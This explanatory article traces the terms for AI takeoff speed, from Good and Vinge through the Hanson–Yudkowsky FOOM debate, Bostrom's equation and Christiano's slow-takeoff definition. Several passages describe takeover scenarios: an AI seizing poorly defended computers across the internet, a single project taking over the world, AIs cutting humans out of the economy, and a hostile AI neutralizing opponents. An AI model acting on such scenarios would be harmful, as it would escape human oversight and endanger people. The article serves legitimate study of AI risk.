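# Hard takeoff, FOOM and slow takeoff: the words for how fast AI will advance

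## Where did "hard takeoff", "soft takeoff" and "FOOM" come from?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence at about the human level to artificial intelligence far beyond it. Guesses about how long this would take range from hours to decades. Since the late 1990s, people debating the question have developed terms for how fast it might happen, including hard and soft takeoff, FOOM, and fast and slow takeoff.

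Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each gain makes the next one easier or quicker. It is the usual reason for expecting a short takeoff. Timelines, which are separate from takeoff speed, concern how long it will be from now until some milestone, such as AGI. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2090 and superintelligence a week later has long timelines but predicts a very fast takeoff.

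Authors also differ on when takeoff begins. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started" in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), while granting that robots were not yet walking the streets. People who date takeoff from the arrival of AGI would probably have called this premature, but those who date it from when AI begins to speed up research might have agreed.

### The explosion and the singularity

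The argument behind these terms is older than the terms themselves. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

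Good's premises don't determine how long the explosion takes. Suppose each redesign doubles a machine's ability and the first takes a year. If every later redesign takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years, and so does any larger number. If every redesign takes a year, ten doublings take ten years. If each takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements were made first, ten doublings take 1,023 years. Most later disagreement about takeoff speed is about which of these three cases the world resembles.

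Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the runaway its other famous name, the technological "singularity". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, traced the idea to a column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, developed it more fully and listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote there that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also wrote that the change might come in the blink of an eye, and pointed to a story by the novelist Greg Bear in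 which it takes a matter of hours.

The singularity is essentially a claim about what we can foresee. Vinge (2007) wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that events after the creation of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual dimension are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. That could be true whether the change took an afternoon or thirty years, so people who accepted the singularity still needed words for its speed.

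### The Extropians list, 1998

The terms appeared on the Extropians email list, where enthusiasts of life extension, nanotechnology and thinking machines met. In May 1998 two members, Dan Clemmensen and Anders Sandberg, were arguing over whether the transition to superintelligence would be a "spike" or a "swell". In Clemmensen's spike, one person or a handful sets off a transition that takes days or weeks and produces a single superintelligence. Sandberg expected a swell, which would involve a large part of the research community or perhaps all of society, last about a decade and produce many superintelligences.

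Clemmensen and Sandberg disagreed mainly about whether one discovery leads quickly to the next. Clemmensen thought that a person working with a computer might find a way of amplifying intelligence strong enough to let the pair find another, and so on. Sandberg (1998), in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, replied that such methods mostly sharpen particular skills. A team that improves the human-computer interface does not learn nanotechnology by doing so, and it may be quicker to give the new interface to people who already know the field. Both accepted that history favored the swell, since movable type and the computer had amplified human intelligence without setting off a spike. Clemmensen's side answered that history is a poor guide because a spike can only happen once. The disagreement was better specified than many later ones because the two men treated speed, the number of people involved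 and the number of resulting minds as separate questions.

That September the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the concept of the singularity. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), 34 people received invitations to comment and 13 did so, after which anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians list. The invitees included Good, as well as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would both shape the later vocabulary.

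On 16 September Hanson forwarded Vinge's reply to the list. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) divided the possible futures into three cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. This is the earliest known use of the pair, but it may well not be the first, and nobody has established who coined the terms. Vinge did not define either one, as a writer might when introducing a new term, and in the same discussion Yudkowsky, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, wrote of the "relatively long takeoff time" of human intelligence enhancement.

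Vinge also ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, meaning one that arises across great numbers of small networked devices. His second was a scenario with no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humans and machines merging into one global organism. Vinge expected Metaman's takeoff to be "gentle".

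Hanson complained that among people who foresee big, fast change, "few seem to agree on what that is or why they think that" (*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). After Vinge replied, Hanson concluded that "singularity" just meant that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge's views on speed were not part of the concept. Hanson had already suggested his own measure, the growth rate of world economic product. Few on the list adopted it at the time, but it was later revived.

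### SL4 and *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then about twenty, had a scale of "shock levels" for ideas about the future, in which the singularity was at the top level, four. The mailing list SL4 took its name from this scale. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list for people who could discuss the most shocking material coherently. They mainly discussed AGI and whether it would be dangerous by default. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) said the list was for advanced topics and had moderators to keep it that way.

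The Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grew out of the same circle. It aimed to build a "seed AI". Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described this as a program that would start out dumber than a human but could redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passed human ability. The plan set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005. Those dates were badly wrong, but an error about timelines has no bearing on how long the final rise in ability would take.

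*Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky's book-length treatment of how to build a seed AI that stays benevolent, defines a hard takeoff in its glossary as the singularity scenario in which a mind goes from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence" in days or hours. The starting point is less clear than the time span, because a takeoff may begin below the human level and Yudkowsky acknowledges in another entry that "human-equivalence" is an ambiguous and arguable term. According to a related entry, AIs of roughly human ability would exist "very briefly, if at all" in a hard takeoff, so people would have almost no time to live alongside, study or bargain with them.

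That glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff". Its closest term is "controlled ascent", a rule that an AI's self-improvement should not outpace its programmers' guidance. For a very young AI, this could mean automatically saving its state and halting if self-improvement suddenly accelerates. Controlled ascent is a precaution that builders choose, whereas Vinge's soft takeoff was something that might happen without anyone choosing it. Yudkowsky (2001) also separated what might happen from what builders should choose in *Re: making microsingularities*, a May 2001 reply to a critic on the Extropians list. He insisted that the issue had been whether a hard takeoff was possible, and doubted that a deliberately slow singularity would help much anyway.

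By then, "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" were in common use. In *Re: singularity logic loop*, Yudkowsky (2002) quotes a list member who recalled a group at the Extro 5 conference comparing soft and hard takeoffs. The member treated hardness as a matter of degree, and the "hardest" scenario they knew of was one in which an AI writes all the necessary software for itself in the last few minutes. The blog post *Better word than "singularity" - "The Takeoff"* later proposed retiring the word "singularity", arguing that students of the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs.

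Vinge (2005) defined both terms in a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may never agree on exactly when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" because it would arrive like an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning. An innocent experiment, a marketing coup or the climax of an arms race might trigger one. He hoped instead that people would amplify their own intelligence and so keep up with events as the runaway approached. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that most of his friends who discussed the singularity with him thought the hundred-hour version terribly unlikely.

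### FOOM

FOOM is a sound effect, the noise of something going up all at once. It isn't an acronym, though the capitals mislead people. On the old discussion page for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, a reader asked what the letters stood for.

The earliest use of "foom" that anyone has pointed to is in a post by Hanson of 19 November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he and Yudkowsky were debating whether a single AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* cited it while correcting a false origin story from the language model GPT-4, but was not sure whether Yudkowsky had coined the term. If the date is right, the first person known to have used the word in writing was Hanson, the skeptic in the debate, though he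 may have been repeating a term already in use. His "AI Go Foom" opens the main exchange in the book that he, Yudkowsky and colleagues made from the debate.

Yudkowsky adopted "FOOM" and used it to mean a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. Unlike "hard takeoff", the term specifies a cause (recursive self-improvement) and a place (a single AI or project). The scenario Vinge thought most likely in 1998, a very hard takeoff spread across countless small devices, would be as fast as a FOOM but not confined to a single AI or project. If archaeologists dug up a cache of advanced ancient technology and used it to build a superintelligence within a week, that would also be a hard takeoff but not a FOOM, because no AI would have improved itself.

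People have never kept to that careful usage. Even in 2008, Hanson titled a post about software copies of human brains "Emulations Go Foom", and Carl Shulman, another participant, answered with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". The older wiki entry, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, treats a hard takeoff and "an AI going FOOM" as the same thing. The current entry, LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, does too, and adds that people casually say "AI FOOM" for takeoff in general. In that casual usage, even a takeoff lasting decades would be a FOOM, which would have made no sense to either debater.

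The word also became a meme, and skeptics found it easy to mock. "Foomer" joined "doomer" as an often unfriendly nickname for people who expect a runaway. Some who wanted the public to take the danger seriously came to think the word was a liability, and the title of that Effective Altruism Forum post is a plea to drop it. One commenter there replied that silly names often do well. The commenter's examples were "Brexit", which began as a play on "Grexit", and "YIMBY", a joke built on another joke that now names an effective movement for building housing. But "FOOM" is less clear than "Brexit", which everyone in British politics understood, because a listener cannot tell whether the speaker means a speed, a mechanism or the whole subject.

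### Bostrom's calendar

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom, by then a philosopher at Oxford, classified takeoffs by how long they take to go from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also proposed an equation for the growth of a system's intelligence, but the classes don't depend on it. He distinguished them because the length of a takeoff affects how people can respond. Decades leave time for new institutions, treaties and training, while in a takeoff of hours people can rely only on what they prepared beforehand.

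| Source | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | hard: days or hours | none | no glossary entry |
| Vinge, 2005 | hard: perhaps under 100 hours | none | soft: years |
| LessWrong, current entry | hard: minutes, days or months | none | soft: years or decades |
| Bostrom, 2014, in *Superintelligence 6* | fast: minutes to days | moderate: months or years | slow: decades or centuries |

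The older terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" do not match Bostrom's three classes exactly. A three-year takeoff is soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom. A three-month takeoff is hard on LessWrong but also moderate for Bostrom, and a three-week takeoff falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes.

Anyone can check a definition based on calendar time, given agreement on when to start counting, but it doesn't describe how the takeoff happens. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense could come from one machine or a whole industry, and a slow one could be smooth or come in jumps. Bostrom also used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano used "slow takeoff" in 2018 for a change that could be over in a few years.

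## Why did Yudkowsky expect a sudden takeoff, and why did Hanson doubt it?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on Overcoming Bias for several weeks in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a FOOM. Hanson also expected fast change: he thought past trends pointed to a world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster, after a transition of several years. But he doubted that a single project could leave everyone else behind.

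### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky's argument began with what he called optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you put the parts of a car together at random, you will almost never get something that drives. Natural selection and human thought can both produce such designs, but Yudkowsky observed in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" that neither has done much to improve itself. Evolution built cats and human brains, but only a few of its products, such as sexual reproduction, changed how evolution works. People invented writing and science with brains much like those of the first farmers.

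An AI that understood its own design could go further by improving itself. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky imagined a programmer asking a sophisticated AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. Because the AI also stores and retrieves memories, it could install its answer in itself and start the next job with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year returns $500 over fifty years if the owner spends each payment, but the gain is about $11,600 if the owner puts every payment into more bonds at the same rate. Without reinvestment, returns follow y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. With reinvestment, the equation becomes dy/dt = my, so the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated. Yudkowsky did not think such simple equations could describe a real AI, but he used them to explain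 why he did not expect the future to continue past trends.

Some loops of this kind soon stop producing gains. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and then find nothing more to improve. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones on average, only about a quarter of one percent of the original number remain after 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.0006, there are about 400 times as many as at the start. He concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". He thought a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he called a narrow keyhole.

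Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns do not diminish sharply before the human level was human evolution. He argued that selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. It also didn't take an enormous brain, since ours is only about three times the size expected for a primate with our bodies. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that one improvement had led to another, for example that skill at modeling other apes' minds had helped our ancestors model their own.

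"Hard Takeoff" adds reasons for suddenness that do not depend on recursion. An AI that was improving slowly on a thousand processors might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and have far more computing power within minutes. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so a machine might think very quickly as soon as it could think well. Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM once an AI could do AI theory. He refused to draw a growth curve for it because he thought jumps and bottlenecks would make the curve unreliable.

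The evolutionary evidence doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it covers brains only up to the human level and the question is what happens above it. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could surpass us just by correcting them. In the comments on "What Core Argument?", Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Even if there is plenty of room for improvement above the human level, we still don't know how quickly people or AIs would find the improvements.

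### Why Hanson expected the world to keep up

Hanson started from tools that help people make better tools. He imagined a company, UberTool, that would keep its inventions to itself and use them to make more inventions until it could dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart had seen early on that computers could help people improve computers, and he had a skilled team working on it for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without dominating any industry. Hanson's explanation, in "Friendly Teams", was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

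Yudkowsky was astonished to see anyone compare Engelbart's computer mouse to a self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, so Yudkowsky thought the process was not recursive enough. In an exchange under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he explained that adding recursion meant replacing an equation such as y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). Hanson replied that if recursion was a definite change to an equation, it was unclear how a process could have too little of it. He also considered it an open question which AIs would make that change. Elsewhere, he argued that economies already contain many loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another, and that the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate.

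Hanson thought minds were more like cities than equations, because he expected a good mind, like a good city, to depend on getting a great many details right. In a 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", he noted that the land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organized the city, though nobody deeply understood why it worked so well. He pointed out that nobody worries that a genius will discover a theory of cities, build a city vastly better than New York and use the profits to conquer the world.

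This led him to distinguish a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular features. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and their developers follow common standards, the whole industry can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A project that relied on architecture to get ahead would need a rapid series of deep insights, each helping it reach the next. Hanson calculated in "Wrapping Up" that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective, which he still thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

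Hanson understood whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain, better than any other route to machine intelligence. In "Emulations Go Foom" he predicted that dozens of groups would compete once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead. It would soon sell its emulations because the revenue would be irresistible, and information about its methods would leak. The copied workers would then speed up the whole economy, as farming and industry had done.

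Carl Shulman thought this underestimated what copying could do. A government could scan a few loyal experts and make millions of workers with the same aims, who could improve the technology in secret and take control of the world before rivals caught up. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, and pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman's scenario doesn't require an AI to discover a deep theory of intelligence, because one project might pull ahead simply by copying its best staff.

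### Speed and locality

Yudkowsky recognized that most critics of his scenario objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local", the idea that one AI or project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson agreed, writing near the end of the main exchange that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how easily AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that two AIs that saw the same apple would form concepts in different internal languages. He thought swapping improvements between AIs of different designs would be even harder than swapping concepts, so an AI's gains would mostly stay within that AI. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of styles and then settle on standards. He thought that academics neglected sharing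 because they got more credit for papers than for working systems, and that commercial developers would have more reason to cooperate.

Yudkowsky cared less about the exact speed than his talk of weeks and hours suggests. In "What I Think, If Not Why" he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his core argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before. So speed mattered mostly because it affected whether others could catch up or intervene.

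Hanson and Yudkowsky also measured the AI's growth differently. Hanson counted its total capacity to do things, roughly as an economist counts output, and estimated that an AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in a week. Some of his incredulity was therefore about a figure that Yudkowsky had not proposed and did not recognize. Yudkowsky expected humans to spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machines.

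A takeoff shared among many AIs might still be bad for humans. Yudkowsky thought it was much easier to show that AIs would keep up with one another than to show that humans would keep up with AIs, and he expected that fast AIs could easily cut slow humans out of the economy. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep peace among themselves, and that attacking humans would threaten those institutions. Settling the speed of takeoff would not resolve this dispute, which is about law and cooperation.

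### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, Yudkowsky tried to make the argument easier to test. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), he identified the central issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its mental work to increase its ability to do more, by designing larger or faster computers or better algorithms. The return is how much ability each round of work adds.

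Suppose an AI begins with 10 units of ability and gains 10% in every round of self-improvement. Its ability will grow faster and faster. A second AI also begins with 10 units, but it gains 1 unit in the first round, half a unit in the next, then a quarter, and its gains keep halving. It will never get past 12. Both AIs have 11 units after one round, so someone who saw only that round could not tell which one would keep accelerating.

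The evidence in the report includes human evolution, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs. All of it is hard to interpret:

- Our ancestors' brains grew, but this does not show directly how much intelligence an increase in brain size buys. In a short summary of the report, Yudkowsky read the growth as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because its wiring had improved.
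- Chips improved exponentially while human brains stayed much the same, which suggests faster progress if the designers also sped up. But the industry kept spending more on research, so the trend does not show what a constant effort would achieve.
- Chess programs that rely on search need exponentially more computing for steady gains in rank. Human players seem to improve roughly in line with study. An AI's returns might depend on which of these it resembled.

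The report does not claim to settle which curve is right. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its possible curves and say which ones history has already ruled out, and he left many of the questions open for economists. According to *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), an announcement from his institute, MIRI, people had written several formulas for sudden economic growth but had made very little attempt to treat Good's intelligence explosion formally. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky had told readers to expect either a flatline or a FOOM, and by 2013 he was asking for the mathematics that might show why.

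### Bostrom's equation

The equation that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* offers a simpler framework:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. The rate at which the system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

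If recalcitrance is constant and the AI supplies all the optimization power, in proportion to its intelligence, then O = cI for some constant c. This gives dI/dt = (c/R)I, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. The table shows three cases in which intelligence, optimization power and recalcitrance all start at 1, with time in years.

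| Recalcitrance | Equation | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises in step with intelligence | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| constant | dI/dt = I | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | dI/dt = I² | 2 | 10 | 100 |

In the last case, intelligence would become infinite after exactly one year. No physical machine could do that, so the equation must stop applying before then.

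AI could improve gradually, without stalling or exploding, under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky allowed. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, an AI that starts at 1 reaches 36 after ten years and is still growing, though by a smaller percentage each year. Gradual growth doesn't need the exact balance that exponential growth needs in this model. Yudkowsky could still reply that the equation's unit of time need not be a human year, and that the same curve might play out in a week.

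Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. He expected investment to surge once AI reached the human level, followed by a "crossover", after which the AI itself would do most of the work of improving it. Recalcitrance, or how hard the AI is to improve, might also be low, since a project could buy more hardware or have its AI read the internet. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group that produced *Superintelligence 6*, thought this argument was weak. She argued that if hardware and reading are easy ways to improve an AI, its builders will probably have used them before it reaches the human level. More investment would also leave one project far short of doing as much useful work as the rest of the world.

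She used Google to illustrate the problem of crossover. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their time searching, they save 0.05% of their working hours. The faster search engine helps Google improve, but the effect will be too small to notice for a long time. Most tools contribute this little to their own development, and Bostrom's argument holds only if AI is an exception.

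The history of other technologies does not show clearly whether recalcitrance will rise or fall. As *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out, costs in many industries fall steadily as cumulative production rises, but partly because of progress elsewhere in the economy. When people optimize a single system, returns often diminish.

A more basic objection is that optimization power, recalcitrance and intelligence have no agreed measures. One commenter in Grace's group asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as intelligent, or whether its improvement should be measured by how many more days ahead it can forecast the weather. The choice matters because a quantity that doubles every year rises in a straight line if you measure its logarithm. The equation also defines recalcitrance through the ratio of effort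 to progress, so someone who sees slow progress can always say that recalcitrance was high. The equation helps people say where they disagree, but they can't use it to predict a takeoff until someone measures its terms independently.

### How each man judged the debate later

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was again about locality, meaning whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience vote shifted toward Hanson, but he gave this little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such contests.

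In "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Hanson again found it implausible that a single project would quickly match the capacity of the whole world. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later.

In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate" (2017), Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. The program had taught itself Go in days without studying human games, and it had surpassed earlier versions trained on them. It had not needed centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory had built it with a fairly simple design. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task, for which a few good tools might be enough, while general intelligence might still need a great many.

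Yudkowsky also admitted that his own picture had been wrong, though he thought events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than that picture was. In September 2021 he wrote that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. That year, in his dialogue with Paul Christiano, he claimed that later history had supported his views better than Hanson's.

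Outsiders disagree about who was right. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, noted that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made Hanson's preferred scenario less likely. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gave Hanson a slight advantage on the incidental predictions that could already be checked. It counted the sharing of learned content in his favor, because people can merge some image-generating models just by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters objected that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

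Language models match neither man's expectations well. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one at a time. General learning methods have done far better, which favors Yudkowsky. But the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Hanson had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that an AI would need to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Several companies have also built comparable models, which is closer to Hanson's expectation than to a local FOOM. This evidence doesn't show what happens once an AI can redesign itself without help.

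Hanson restated his view in 2023, in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about ten years at some point in the next few centuries. It might then double in size within months, compared with about fifteen years now. Der Spiegel (2026) explained "foom" to German readers and reported Anthropic's view that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

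## What does "slow takeoff" mean, and is it slow?

In 1998, Hanson suggested measuring the singularity by the growth of world output. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) used that measure to define "slow takeoff". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling first, the takeoff is fast.

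An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100%. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, so even the "slow" path begins with growth about six times as fast as today's.

The four-year period has to end before the one-year period starts. Otherwise, any growing economy that doubled in one year would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, so every takeoff would count as slow. Output may also never double in a single year. Matthew Barnett, whose *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen meanings of the term, calls a future without very rapid growth "no takeoff".

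AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Christiano's test to longer timescales by checking whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this measure. The less certain case coincides with the beginning of farming, and the data for such early periods are sparse.

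### A slightly worse AI

Christiano reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so someone will probably build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an incredibly capable one. He argued that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with nearly as much effect on economic growth and military power as the better one. He imagined AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year arriving years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

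If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier investors would have had reason to spend half as much on a weaker AI that could only transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. Christiano therefore expected AI to have radically changed the world before AGI arrived, while he thought believers in fast takeoff were picturing AGI arriving in a world much like that of 2018.

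Christiano thought the best argument against a slow takeoff was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimp brains are about a third the size of ours, but chimps are far worse than us at making technology. If an AI just short of the human level resembled a chimp, it would be almost useless, and the next small improvement would make it vastly more useful. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimps for their ability to do science or build machines. AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a major exception to the usual pattern of gradual improvement.

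### The line between slow and fast

AI can improve steadily and still fail Christiano's test. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might have little effect on the economy until it is almost powerful enough to transform it, even if AI output has been growing for years. Christiano responded with a simple case in which AI can do any human job, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

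The figures in this table illustrate that case and are not Christiano's. Human output is set at 1 when the first one-year doubling begins.

| | Human output stays flat | Human output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total output four years before | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Total output when the doubling year begins | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Total output when it ends | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| Growth over the preceding four years | 1.98 times | 2.19 times |
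| Result | fast | slow |

In the flat case, the economy first doubles in a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the economy had not quite doubled over those four years. With ordinary human growth of 3% a year, it does double over the same period, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow only 1.67 times over the preceding four years, even with the same human growth, and the takeoff would be clearly fast.

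Christiano thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, but expected other things to slow takeoff. People and AIs will probably produce more together than separately, so AI should raise output before it can replace anyone completely. More AI workers would also need more computers to run experiments on. But if AIs work mostly on AI research, they could speed it up while they amount to only millions of workers and are still a small part of the economy. He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and might be slow by others, depending on how much value they give to AI research. This ambiguity considerably weakens the definition, since its main attraction was that people could check it.

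Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on AI Impacts' study of past doublings, objected to measuring takeoff by output at all. He argued that the moment that matters is when people can no longer do much to reduce the danger from AI, and that this could come before growth accelerates. Companies might need years to put a new technology to use across the economy, while a hostile AI would only need to neutralize its opponents. He compared this to European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output didn't accelerate much until the nineteenth century.

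Christiano still expected growth to come first, because companies could develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies. Kokotajlo preferred to judge takeoff by whether people get warnings, whether they take the risk seriously, how many AI projects are competing and how strange the world has become. These are harder to measure than output but closer to what people preparing for AI need to know.

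### Jumps in other technologies

The terms "continuous" and "discontinuous" describe whether AI stays near its earlier trend, so they don't depend on the size of the economy. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrives. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. At that rate, it would take 100 years to reach 800. If it gets there in five, the discontinuity is 95 years.

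AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 technological trends. It identifies ten clear breaks from a trend, each equal to more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a converted bomber in 1919, was about 350 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross the ocean.

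The first transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but they couldn't affect the transatlantic speed record until they could fly across the ocean. By then they were much faster than ships.

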